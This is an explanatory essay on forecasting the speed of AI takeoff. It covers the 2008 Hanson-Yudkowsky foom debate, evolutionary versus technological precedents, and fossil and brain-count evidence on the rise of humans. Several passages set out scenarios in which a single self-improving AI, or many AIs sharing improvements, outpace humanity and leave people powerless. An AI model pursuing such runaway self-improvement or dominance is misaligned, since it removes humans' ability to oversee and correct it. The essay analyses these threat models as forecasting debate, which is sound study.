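# Biological evolution or ordinary technology: which precedent should guide expectations about AI takeoff

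## What the dispute is about

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to ability far beyond it. Forecasters disagree about how abrupt it will be. No AI takeoff has happened before, so many of them reason from other past changes. Some cite the rise of humans among the apes, which looks sudden against the long history of animal life. Others cite ships, engines and computers, most of which improved gradually. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over these precedents in 2008. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend), has since become the best-known defender of the gradual view.

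### How fast, and whether it jumps

People in this debate often confuse how long takeoff will last with whether AI's abilities will break from their previous trend.

The length of a takeoff depends on how its start and end are defined. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe two influential definitions in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom counted the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people in virtually every field. He called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries, moderate if it lasted months or years, and fast if it lasted minutes to days. Christiano defined takeoff by economic growth, calling it slow if world output doubles over some four-year stretch before it first doubles within a single year. World output now takes about 25 years to double, so even Christiano's "slow"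 means growth several times faster than today's. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) measures the time from a model that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every domain. It puts this at 18 months with the leading developer at full speed, using a figure from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

Continuity is a separate matter. A takeoff is continuous if capability follows its earlier trend, which may itself be steep, and discontinuous if capability jumps far above that trend. Suppose, for illustration, that a single score could measure what AI can do, and take three invented histories of it:

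| Year | Slow, continuous | Fast, continuous | Slow, with one jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 200 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 400 | 121 |
| 3 | 133 | 800 | 400 |
| 4 | 146 | 1,600 | 440 |
| 5 | 161 | 3,200 | 484 |

The score in the middle column doubles every year, so the growth shouldn't surprise anyone who has noticed the pattern. The score in the right-hand column grows by 10 percent a year except in year 3, when it more than triples, a gain that would have taken over twelve years at the old rate. Yet by year 5 the score that grew smoothly is more than six times the one that jumped.

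*Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* makes the same point with Mount Everest, where every spot is at nearly the same height as the spot a millimetre away, yet skiing down is still dangerous. The essay discusses a 2023 model by Tom Davidson, who estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. Many people had called that sort of forecast "slow takeoff". *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* criticizes this usage and argues that a smooth takeoff may well be faster in calendar time, because each generation of AI helps to build the next, whereas in a sharp takeoff AI contributes little to AI research until near the end.

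The trend need not be a constant percentage either. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) considers a measure of intelligence that grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third. If the rate keeps rising by ten points a month, the measure reaches 67 times its starting value after ten months. A forecaster who assumed steady growth of 10 percent would have expected 2.6 times and would report a large break from the trend, while one who had noticed the rising rate would report none. Early data may not show which forecaster has the right curve. The paper concludes that, without strong assumptions about the curve's shape, local measurements can neither confirm nor rule out that an explosion is under way.

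Whether AI progress looks smooth or sudden also depends on what it is plotted against. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assumes that general capabilities rise fairly smoothly with computing power, data and research effort, but does not assume that they rise smoothly over calendar time. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work.) If AI systems take over AI research, research effort could itself rise sharply, and progress that looks like a jump over calendar time would still be on trend when plotted against effort.

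The choice of what to measure raises the same difficulty. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of a later round of the debate, imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. When it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a paper in a minor journal, but when it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely. Economic output could also fail to reflect gradual progress. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes AI that improves gradually but barely affects the economy until it is close to transforming it. World output might then skip Christiano's four-year doubling even though the technology improved gradually.

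### Reasoning from past cases

Suppose a homeowner wants to know how long her new kitchen will take. She can add up the work (two days to strip out the old one, a week for pipes and wiring, and about a week for cabinets and tiles) and get a little over two weeks. Forecasting from the details of the case in this way is called the inside view. Or she can ask her neighbours, hear that their kitchens took about ten weeks, and expect hers to take ten. This is the outside view, which means forecasting from the record of similar cases. The neighbours' kitchens are her reference class, the set of past cases she considers similar enough to the new one to base a forecast on.

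The outside view often does better, because people who add up the steps leave out problems such as late deliveries or damp behind the wall. But its estimate depends on which class of past jobs the homeowner uses. If her builder's last five jobs were bathrooms that took four weeks each, she has to decide whether a stranger's kitchen or her own builder's bathroom is the closer match. That means looking at the details of the jobs, which is partly a return to the inside view. The possible precedents for AI differ from each other much more than kitchens and bathrooms do, and justifying any one of them is itself a hard problem.

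### Evolution and training

Natural selection is change in a population's genes because some variants lead to more offspring than others. Parents pass on their genes with occasional random changes. Most of these changes have no effect or are harmful, but occasionally one helps its carriers survive and reproduce, and it spreads, sometimes slowly. In the simplest model, a variant whose carriers leave 1 percent more offspring than everyone else takes about 700 generations to go from one individual in a thousand to half the population, which is roughly 17,000 years for humans. Selection acts only on present differences in reproduction, so it favours intelligence only where intelligence leads to more offspring.

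Gradient descent is the usual way of training a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. The training program runs the network on examples, measures the error, computes how each weight affects that error, and moves all the weights slightly to reduce it. Each weight *w* becomes *w* − *η* × ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* is the error, ∂*L*/∂*w* is its slope as that weight changes, and *η* is a small step size. For example, a toy network might have one weight, which multiplies its input. If the input is 2, the right answer is 6, and the weight starts at 1, then the output is 2 and the squared error is 16, with a slope of −16. With a step size of 0.05, the weight moves to 1.8, the output rises to 3.6, and the squared error falls to 5.76. Further steps bring the weight close to 3, which gives the right answer. Training a large language model means doing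 this for billions of weights at once.

Evolution and AI training can each produce something that then learns on its own. Evolution shaped the human brain, and each brain learns a language and a trade within one lifetime, without any change to the person's genes. A training run shapes a model, and the finished model can learn a new task from the instructions and examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. The outer process is the optimiser that shapes the learner, which is evolution or the training run. The inner process is the learning that the brain or model then does.

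The rise of humans involved both biological evolution and technology, at very different speeds. According to Yudkowsky, natural selection built brains for chipping flint handaxes and outwitting other people, and those brains later turned out to be general enough for nuclear engineering, which took new ways of thinking but no new biology. So "humans took off quickly" can refer to genetic change or to what people learned, and an argument that conflates the two may be wrong.

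### The two inferences

The evolution precedent is the inference that AI will rise abruptly because humans rose rapidly. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* summarizes it this way: humans became much more capable within a few million years of diverging from chimpanzees, which was very fast compared with what came before, and this supports the idea that AI will at some point do the same. The full argument has three premises.

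E1. The biological change that separates humans from other apes was small.

E2. That change brought an enormous gain in power over the world.

E3. AI development is a search for intelligence that resembles the evolution of humans in whatever respects made the human gain so sudden.

Conclusion: at some point a modest further change to AI systems will probably produce a jump in what they can do.

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* estimates that the steps from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee and from chimpanzee to human each multiplied the number of neurons by about four, but only the second led to spaceships. The second step took about 7 million of the roughly 500 million years of animal evolution. The same share of AI's history since the mid-1950s is about one year. The essay calls this comparison forced, and it supports no conclusion about AI unless E3 holds.

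The technology precedent is the inference from the mostly gradual improvement of engineered technologies to a gradual rise of AI.

T1. Technologies that many people are working to improve rarely jump far above their earlier trend.

T2. AI is a technology of that kind, and improves in the way the others did.

Conclusion: AI will probably not jump far above its earlier trend.

The DeepMind paper relies on this inference and supports T1 with an explanation as well as a historical count. When thousands of researchers work on a problem, they split it into many parts, and a breakthrough on one part usually leaves the others as bottlenecks. The paper allows an exception for a sufficiently large paradigm change, which is one way T2 could fail.

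The two arguments reach conflicting conclusions from mostly compatible premises. A person can accept both that small biological changes made humans powerful and that technologies rarely jump. The remaining dispute is over E3 and T2, the premises about which of the two histories AI resembles. Christiano disputes E3 in his reply to the human case, arguing that AI developers are trying to make their systems useful, whereas evolution did not select chimpanzees for skill at science or technology. Neither conclusion is certain, and Christiano himself gives a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

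The technology precedent is a different argument from the economic-growth precedent, though writers often group them together. Forecasters who use the economic-growth precedent infer the size and speed of the next acceleration in world output from those that followed farming and industry. They should expect growth to speed up a great deal, even if no single invention jumps above its trend.

### What depends on the answer

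In a continuous takeoff, systems somewhat weaker than the dangerous ones come first, so people can see that something large is happening, test those systems, and involve governments. In a discontinuous takeoff, there may be little warning, and researchers would need to have safety methods ready before they could test them on similar systems.

AI companies have built their plans around their expectations about takeoff. OpenAI writes in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it used to expect AI to go from solving toy problems to changing the world in a single discontinuous moment, and that it initially withheld GPT-2 with this view in mind. It now regards the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and it releases models step by step so that it can learn from each how to make the next one safe. DeepMind also assumes that progress will be continuous, and on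 that basis it prepares for foreseeable improvements rather than for arbitrarily powerful AI. Its plan can absorb some surprises, provided that they are rare and limited to narrow skills, and that no model goes from hopeless to reliable at a task in one step.

*A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, a signed essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's site, objects that OpenAI never explains what it means by "continuous". The word can hardly mean slow and gradual, since the same OpenAI page predicts a transformation that will start within a few years and make the world more different from today's than today's is from that of the 1500s. If it means predictable, the essay argues, that is little comfort, because a predictable upheaval can still be dangerous. That seems right about speed, but it doesn't show that testing today's models is uninformative,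 since lessons can carry over between similar systems even if they arrive only months apart. A fast, continuous takeoff removes the time to act on those lessons.

The public might get less warning than developers. Sarma and colleagues point out that capabilities could rise quickly inside laboratories while their use spreads slowly through the wider economy, so outsiders would see little until a company released what it had.

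## The 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

In late 2008 Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who then shared a blog, spent about a month arguing over whether a single AI could improve itself fast enough to overtake the rest of the world. They called this "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts, some of the comments and the transcript of a 2011 rematch. They chose opposite precedents even though they disagreed little about the past. When Yudkowsky posted a long account of how life began and took over the Earth, Hanson replied that he had no important disagreement with it.

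They also agreed on much about AI. By Hanson's summary, both thought machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, with almost unprecedented impact. Neither expected the change to be slow. Past growth suggested to Hanson that the transition would last a few years at most, after which the world economy would double every week to every month. He expected the transition to come from brain emulations, which are computer copies of particular human brains, and guessed that these were two to six decades away. Yudkowsky instead expected people to write an AI directly.

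Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed most about whether one project could leave everyone else behind, so their debate was more about how local takeoff would be than about how fast it would be. Hanson estimated a less than 1 percent chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and thought Yudkowsky's estimate was over 10 percent.

### Two lists of precedents

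Hanson looked for times when the overall growth rate rose suddenly and stayed higher. He counted perhaps four: the arrival of animal brains about 600 million years ago, of humans about 2 million years ago, of farming about 10,000 years ago and of industry about 200 years ago. He relied mostly on the last three.

Yudkowsky looked for new kinds of optimisation process, meaning anything that can hit small targets in a large space of possibilities. Before life began, he argued, nothing in the universe searched cumulatively. A star that burned for unusually long did nothing to make the next star burn longer. The first molecule that copied itself began natural selection, which builds each new design on earlier ones that worked. The human brain was the next great change on his list. Natural selection takes millions of years to produce a complex new design, while a programmer can design a machine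 with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

Yudkowsky told Hanson that farming "sets too low a standard" for AI, because it fed many more brains without changing how a brain works. Through almost all of history, he argued, the process that made improvements stayed nearly fixed while its products got better. Natural selection produced cats, but cats didn't change how natural selection works, and modern scientists have much the same brains as the first farmers. An AI that could rewrite its own program would be improving the process that makes the improvements. Yudkowsky thought only the dawn of life was comparable in size.

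Hanson tried to test this theory against the record of past growth. If changes to the optimiser matter most, the largest jumps in growth should coincide with the start of natural selection and of human culture, and the next largest with cells, sex, writing and science. He thought the record didn't fit this pattern, because farming and industry seemed to have raised the growth rate by about as much as the arrival of humans did. Writing can hardly have caused farming, since few people could write at the time.

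Yudkowsky answered that it had never occurred to him to derive such a prediction, and that growth is a poor measure of how fast designs improve. A new kind of wolf that uses 10 percent more energy and is 20 percent better at hunting may replace the old kind, but if the supply of rabbits is fixed, there will then be fewer wolves. A count of wolves, or of people, can therefore miss an improvement in design. This also leaves little to check his theory against, and Hanson told him that if he couldn't connect his ideas to the historical record, he had better have some other data.

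### Engelbart's tools

Hanson had opened the November posts with an imaginary company, UberTool. The company picks a set of tools that help make one another, improves them in secret, and emerges only when its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that this could work.

Hanson then gave a real example. In 1962 the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email. If a small group with a head start on a powerful technology could ever get far ahead of everyone else, Engelbart's should have had a chance. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson's explanation was that a tool needs thousands of small insights as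 well as a few large ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why anyone who found UberTool implausible should believe the same story about a small team of AIs.

Yudkowsky replied with a comparison to a nuclear reactor. Physicists write *k* for the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. If *k* is below 1 the reaction dies away, and if it is above 1 the reaction grows. In the same way, *k* can stand for the further improvement that each unit of improvement brings. An initial gain *g* then leads to a total of

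*g* + *kg* + *k*²*g* + … = *g* / (1 − *k*), if *k* is below 1.

For example, with a *k* of 0.2, an initial gain of 10 percent eventually grows to 12.5 percent. With a *k* of 1.2, the total gain grows without limit, and the tenth further round alone adds about 62 percent.

Yudkowsky argued that Engelbart's *k* was far below 1, partly because most of the work of thinking happens inside the brain, where a computer mouse doesn't help. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold the share of a writer's mental effort spent fighting the typewriter, a gain he expected to be 20 percent would be only 2 percent. His team also depended on the outside world for nearly all of its technology. A group that produces 1 percent of the progress it uses, and becomes 50 percent more productive, speeds up its overall progress by only half a percent.

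Both theories therefore predict that Engelbart would fail, so his failure can't decide between them. The exchange did clarify that, for Yudkowsky to be right, AI would have to automate the research itself, and a single project would have to do most of the relevant research on its own. He gave reasons to expect a high *k* for such a system, but did not measure it.

### Where the categories come from

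Yudkowsky held that the outside view works when a new case has the same kinds of causes as the old ones. He thought it failed for AI because AI would change the causes. The steady improvement of computer chips, for instance, depends on engineers who think at human speed. He expected chips to improve faster if the engineers thought a million times faster, however long the old trend had lasted. Hanson himself gave a chance of between a quarter and a half that his own trend, the series of growth jumps, would not continue roughly as before.

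Hanson's post "Abstraction, Not Analogy" rejected the choice between shallow analogies and deep causes. An abstraction keeps some features of a thing and ignores the rest, and which features matter depends on the purpose. A hammer and a mask, for example, may have similar textures and colours, which matters for hanging them on a wall but not for packing them. Hanson argued that the useful abstractions for the creation of machine minds came from research on innovation and economic growth, and that by those standards the arrivals of humans, farming and industry were similar to the arrival of AI.

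Yudkowsky's reply, *Whence Your Abstractions?* (2008), objected to Hanson's use of the word "singularities" for human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI. To call them all by that name, he wrote, "is very nearly to finish your thesis right there". Anyone drawing a lesson from the group must first decide that these events belong together, and that decision rests on a theory about what causes them. He added that the people in Hanson's examples learn about a hammer by looking at it, not by grouping it with other things.

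Hanson answered that his categories were not arbitrary, since thousands of researchers had spent decades testing them on other growing systems. That testing is a good reason to trust growth economics about economies, but a weaker reason to trust it about minds that can be redesigned, which those researchers had never observed. Yudkowsky's objection also applies to his own list, however. As one commenter pointed out at the time, "optimisation process" is a very broad category too, and anyone who puts natural selection, the human brain and self-rewriting AI in it is already close to expecting another break in history.

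### A conversation from before humans

Yudkowsky's *Surprised by Brains* (2008) is a dialogue between two observers who have watched the whole history of the universe but have never seen intelligence. They discuss some newly evolved apes with language. Believer thinks these creatures will one day design complex machines within centuries, about a thousand times faster than evolution could. Skeptic might accept that brains are 50 percent faster than natural selection.

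Skeptic has the better evidence. He points out that animal brains have existed for hundreds of millions of years without doing anything of the kind, and that a handaxe is much less impressive than a dividing cell. Brains also have no ribosomes, which assemble proteins in cells, so it is unclear how they would build anything complicated. And if the apes did take off, Skeptic argues, their relatives should keep up, since chimpanzees share 95 percent of their genes and ought to be 95 percent as good at trading ideas. Believer can only suggest possible reasons why chimpanzees would fall behind, such as compound interest on learning, or a threshold below which a mind is missing one essential part. His boldest forecast is that in a billion years brains might design a machine with a thousand parts in as little as a decade.

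Even Believer was far too cautious. Yudkowsky argues that a careful observer who extrapolated from everything seen until then would have failed to predict the rise of humans, so a forecast that sounds absurd is only weakly discredited by sounding that way.

When a reader asked how Yudkowsky's parable was not a surface analogy, he replied, "It is. If it proved anything, the debate would have just ended." In another comment he said that AIs are not like humans, that he had chosen the analogy using knowledge it does not contain, and that its main purpose was to counter "absurdity bias", the habit of dismissing an idea because it sounds ridiculous. One commenter concluded that the parable showed a radical break to be possible but did not make it probable. Whether Skeptic turns out to be wrong also depends on the date chosen. Someone who had made Skeptic's argument about fish, then about dinosaurs,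 and then about early monkeys would have been right each time.

### Whether innovations leak

Hanson answered the dialogue with a different explanation, that chimpanzees fell behind because useful genes can hardly pass between species. When early humans evolved a better brain, chimpanzees had no way to get it, and the improvement could spread only as humans spread. Among people, innovations also spread by imitation and communication. The first farmers and industrialists gained a great deal, but others copied them, so their leads were much smaller than the lead of humans over other apes. On this account, humans pulled so far ahead because other species could not copy their advantage, and their rise is a guide to AI only if AI has a similar barrier to copying.

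Yudkowsky thought the barrier to humans sharing in an AI's advances was obvious. He expected AI to advance mainly by redesigning minds, and a human can't install an improved algorithm in her cortex or run her neurons faster. Hanson replied that this didn't explain why one AI would pull ahead of the other AIs, or why they wouldn't copy what it discovered.

On 3 December Yudkowsky argued that AIs would have trouble sharing knowledge too. Two AIs that see their first apple will each form a concept of it, but they will in effect store their thoughts in different languages, and the problem gets worse if their designs differ. He pointed out that nobody writing an AI program in 2008 bought ready-made knowledge to plug into it, because it was easier to start from raw examples and let the program learn everything again. An AI's improvements would therefore tend to stay inside that AI.

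Three days later Hanson replied that academic researchers use incompatible designs because they want to publish papers, whereas companies with customers have strong reasons to adopt common standards. New technologies usually start in many forms and then converge. Once AI converged, developers could share improvements, and a loner starting from scratch would rarely beat them.

Hanson has so far been closer to right about sharing. Programmers now routinely download models that others have trained and build on them, which Yudkowsky said did not happen. But Yudkowsky also argued that it is much easier to show that AIs won't race ahead of each other than to show that they won't race ahead of humans as a group, and sharing among AIs does not answer this argument. If a thousand AI projects copy one another's improvements and no human brain can use any of them, people end up in the chimpanzees' position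 even though no single AI is far ahead of the others. Hanson replied that AIs would need property rights and similar institutions to keep peace among themselves, and would not want to threaten those institutions by attacking people. With this reply he conceded that humans might fall behind, and argued that they might be safe anyway.

### Hanson's restatement

By 10 December Hanson thought little was left at the core of Yudkowsky's case. He calculated that for an AI to go from unimportance to world domination in a week, its capability would have to double about sixty times, or roughly once every three hours. He wrote that Yudkowsky wanted to compare this with the origins of life and of human minds but had given no reason to accept the comparison. Yudkowsky replied that he hadn't meant so much growth in a single week. He expected that it would take some years of work to bring an AI to a critical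 point, and said that even a two-year foom would be enough for his argument.

In 2012 Yudkowsky complained that debates like this one turn into "reference class tennis", and accused Hanson of treating the farming and industrial revolutions as the one true analogy for AI. Hanson denied this in *Foom Debate, Again* (2013), saying he did not believe that a hidden law made such events alike or set their dates. He used the last three such events only as what he called a useful if weak prior, a starting estimate to adjust as other evidence comes in. He thought they suggested that sudden, lasting rises in growth are very rare, that each has spread its gains more equally than the one before, and that they came mainly from better ways to share innovations.

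Hanson also argued that an AI's ability to redesign itself would probably not cause a jump in the growth rate, because most new factors that affect growth don't. Over the last few million years, many dozens of these factors have appeared, faded or changed in importance, yet the overall rate has jumped only three times. If there had been 60 of them, for example, a typical new one would have a 5 percent chance of causing a jump.

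This is a more careful position than the one Yudkowsky had attacked, but the number of factors is hard to determine. Hanson did not list them, and someone who divided them ten times more finely would get half a percent from the same history. The estimate also treats self-redesign as a typical factor, which Yudkowsky denied it was. Hanson would expect a larger effect if established ideas about growth implied that self-redesign was unusually powerful, but he didn't think they did. His claim that gains have become more equal rests on three events, and the gains were least equal in the one that involved a species barrier.

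### How the debate has aged

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in June 2011, before an audience at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The motion was that the first to achieve an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the pioneers of farming or industry did of theirs. Before the debate, 45 people supported the motion and 40 opposed it. Afterwards, 32 supported it and 33 opposed it, and many more were undecided. Hanson noted that he had "won" but thought it meant little, because in his view contrarians usually win such votes.

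Neither man has changed his mind about who was right. In 2014 Hanson wrote that Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had the same problem as Yudkowsky's view and hardly discussed it. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, he estimated that AI was at least a century away and saw no sign that the current boom differed from earlier ones. AI's progress since then has made that judgement very hard to defend. Yudkowsky claimed in 2021 that his views had matched "the way that history went" better than Hanson's had. Another participant in that discussion objected that this comparison left far too much room for interpretation, because neither side had said in advance which events would count.

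Some of what Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 was specific enough to check, and neither was entirely right. Hanson called it "pure fantasy" that anyone could get human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture. Large language models have come much closer to that than he thought possible. But he also said an AI would have to inherit big chunks of what humanity already knows, and these models learn from enormous quantities of human writing. Yudkowsky expected a well-designed mind to need little data, because he thought intelligence came mostly from a few deep insights about architecture. When someone asked whether he was using neural networks, he answered "emphatically not", but the systems that have advanced furthest are neural networks that their own developers understand poorly.

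Hanson's expectation about brain emulations has held up less well. His range of two to six decades runs from 2028 to 2068, so his timing could still turn out right. But nobody has emulated a human brain, and AI built by other means already does much of the work he thought emulations would do first. His forecast of faster growth doesn't depend on emulations, because he made it without assuming which technology would cause the growth.

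## What the fossil record and comparative biology show about the rise of humans

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over what the rise of humans implies for AI, but said much less about how it happened. The evolution precedent depends on the premises that a small biological change separated humans from other apes (E1) and that this change brought an enormous gain in power (E2). Fossils, stone tools and counts of brain cells give both premises reasonable support. But the biological change was slow, and much of the gain in power came after human brains had stopped growing.

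### Seven million years

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated about 7 million years ago. The earliest hominins, the species on the human side of that split, had brains of around 350 ml, according to *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*. *Homo sapiens* brains averaged 1,499 ml in the late Old Stone Age, more than four times as large. Most of the archaeological dates below come from a review by Key (2026), *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*.

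| Years ago | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 million | Human and chimpanzee lines separate |
| 3.3 million | Oldest known stone tools, in Kenya |
| 2.9 million | Oldowan tools: sharp flakes struck from a stone core |
| 1.8 million | *Homo erectus*, followed by Acheulean tools such as hand-axes |
| 780,000 | Definite use of fire (possible use up to 1.5 million years ago) |
| 400,000 | Wooden spears, digging sticks and structures |
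| 300,000 | *Homo sapiens* |
| 10,000 | Farming |
| 5,000 | Writing |
| 200 | Industry |

Language is a good candidate for an abrupt step in human evolution, but it left no fossils, and researchers can't date it to within a million years. Key reports that the frontal lobes, which include an area used for speech, began to take on a more human form some time after 1.7 million years ago. In experiments, people learn to make stone tools better from a teacher, especially one who can talk, so the makers of the first hand-axes may have needed some language. But the tools that most clearly required knowledge from earlier generations are only about 600,000 years old.

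Brain growth is better documented. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, combined 14 earlier studies covering 233 fossils. Over the 3.2 million years they span, brain volume rose by about a thousandth of one percent per generation, which doubles it every 1.7 million years. He found two periods of growth, from 2.0 to 1.5 million years ago and from 0.7 million to 10,000 years ago, with little change before and between them. Brains have shrunk slightly since. He also estimated how much brain size changed from one generation to the next, up or down, and found that it did not evolve unusually fast, since the amount was almost exactly typical of traits that biologists have measured in living populations.

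By contrast, *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) found that brains grew gradually within each species, and faster in later species, rather than in short bursts separated by long standstills. The team analysed 285 skulls and reran its models on a thousand versions of the data to allow for uncertain dates, body weights and family trees. The two studies measured different things, since Gingerich averaged across the whole lineage while Püschel and colleagues adjusted for body weight and followed each species separately. But neither found a sudden jump to a human-sized brain, and even Gingerich's shorter period of growth lasted half a million years, or some 20,000 generations.

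Brain size isn't a complete measure of ability, either. *Homo floresiensis*, a species about a metre tall that lived on an Indonesian island until about 50,000 years ago, had a brain of around 430 ml. According to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, it still made sophisticated tools.

### A scaled-up primate brain

Neuroscientists used to describe the human brain as an exception among mammals because it is about seven times as large as expected for our body size. *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) argued that this was the wrong comparison. Herculano-Houzel's laboratory had developed a way to break brain tissue down into a liquid and count the cell nuclei, and used it on rodents, insect-eaters and primates. Among rodents, a brain with ten times as many neurons is 35 times as large, because the neurons themselves are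 bigger, while among primates it is only 11 times as large.

The primate rule predicts 93 billion neurons for a brain of 1.5 kg, and the human brain has about 86 billion. A rodent brain of the same weight would have 12 billion. Humans therefore have roughly as many neurons as expected for a primate with their brain size, and differ from other primates mainly in having a larger brain.

By neuron count, the step from chimpanzee to human looks modest. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* reports 6.4 billion neurons in the macaque, and *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* gives an estimate of 28 billion in the chimpanzee. The chimpanzee therefore has 4.4 times as many neurons as the macaque, while humans have only 3.1 times as many as the chimpanzee. *A Connectomic Hypothesis* also suggests that small changes in gene regulation may help to explain the larger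 human brain, by prolonging growth before birth. In laboratory-grown tissue, one stage in the division of the cells that produce neurons lasts nearly five hours longer in humans than in chimpanzees.

Still, a count of neurons leaves out where they are and how they connect. An elephant has about 251 billion neurons, three times as many as a person, but only 5.6 billion are in the cerebral cortex, where humans have 16 billion. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) thinks that most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees lies in better algorithms, meaning better ways of processing information. He points out that selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if enlarging an ape's brain were enough to make a human, evolution should have produced humans much sooner. Herculano-Houzel suggests instead that ability may rise much faster than the number of neurons,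 perhaps with thresholds, because neurons work in combination. Her counts don't test that idea. E1 looks right for the number of neurons and the overall anatomy, but nobody yet knows how much the wiring changed.

### Apes and children

In 2007 the psychologist Esther Herrmann, with Michael Tomasello and others, gave the same tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-and-a-half-year-old children. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on physical problems, such as keeping track of a hidden reward or comparing quantities. They did much better on social problems, such as copying a solution someone had shown them.

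This result suggests that humans start out with a particular advantage in learning from others rather than a general lead in reasoning. But the children had already spent two years among people who talked to them and taught them, and the use of human testers may have put the apes at a disadvantage on the social tasks. Toddlers also go on to learn things that no chimpanzee learns, and a test at that age can't show how much of this later learning comes from better teaching and how much from further brain development.

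Studies of toolmaking show a more gradual difference. *Measuring hierarchical structure across hominid percussive tool-use sequences* compared how much chimpanzees using tools and people making stone tools nested small routines inside larger ones. The chimpanzees' sequences had less nesting than the human ones, and Oldowan toolmaking had less than Acheulean.

### Tools that one person could not invent

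Cumulative culture is knowledge that people pass on and add to across generations, until it exceeds what one individual could discover. In *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, Paige and Perreault (2024) tried to date its beginning by counting the steps needed to make each kind of stone tool. For comparison, they estimated how complex tools could get without cumulative culture, using the tools of chimpanzees and other primates, stones worked by people with no stoneworking experience, and stones flaked at random.

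*ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (ASU News, 2024) reports the results for three periods. Until 1.8 million years ago, toolmaking took 1 to 6 steps, within the range of the comparison cases. From then until 600,000 years ago it took 4 to 7, at most slightly above that range. After that it took 5 to 18. The most complex tools gained one step in the first 2.7 million years and eleven more in the last 600,000. The later increase is the clearest sign of a break in the early archaeological record, and it came more than 6 million years after the split from chimpanzees.

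Other work mostly fits a late date. *Costs of Early Stone Toolmaking cannot Establish the Presence of Know-how Copying* argues that individuals could have worked out the earliest techniques for themselves. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* notes that the later tools include stone points glued to wooden shafts, a technique that is extremely hard to learn just by watching. *A continuous record of early human stone tool production* (Key, Williams and colleagues, 2025) found no gap in the Oldowan record long enough to suggest that people ever lost the knowledge of toolmaking. An unbroken record could mean that each generation learned from the one before, or that individuals kept reinventing the technique.

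Paige and Perreault's date is best read as the latest likely date, because they could count only the steps in stoneworking. Skills in hunting, preparing food or working wood may have accumulated earlier without leaving much trace.

### Yudkowsky's inference from growing brains

Yudkowsky thinks the growth of hominin brains shows that natural selection was not running into diminishing returns as it approached human intelligence. He starts from the fact that the human brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy. Selection should divide energy among the organs so that a little extra would add about the same number of offspring in any of them. If extra energy did more good in the immune system than in the brain, individuals who shifted some of it there would leave more offspring.

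Suppose a mutation improves the wiring, so the brain can do the same work with 19 percent of the body's energy. If more thinking would bring little benefit, the brain should shrink and other organs should get the energy saved, just as someone whose rooms are already bright enough spends less on electricity after buying more efficient bulbs. Hominin brains grew instead, so Yudkowsky concludes that better wiring had made additional brain tissue more valuable.

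He also argues that later improvements did not need exponentially more time. On his rough dates, evolution took 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and only 1.8 million to get from there to *Homo sapiens*. He concedes that these are just three named points and that nobody has shown that the two intervals contain equal improvements. He answers that brain sizes, tools and campfires together look like steady or accelerating progress. He adds that if progress had been getting harder, other species should have had time to catch up, and he gives the example of poison, which millions of species have and none monopolizes.

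Perhaps later improvements were harder to find, but selection was acting more strongly on brains by then. Yudkowsky replies with a standard result from population genetics. If carriers of a mutation leave a fraction *s* more offspring than average, in a population of *N*, the mutation takes about

2 ln(*N*) / *s* generations

to spread from one individual to everybody, and has a chance of only about 2*s* of spreading at all. With a 3 percent advantage and a population of 100,000, this gives 2 × 11.51 / 0.03, or about 768 generations. That is around 19,000 years for humans, and 94 percent of such mutations die out first. With an advantage of 0.3 percent, the time rises to nearly 7,700 generations and the chance of success falls to 0.6 percent. If each improvement to the brain had brought much less benefit than the last, evolution would soon have almost stopped.

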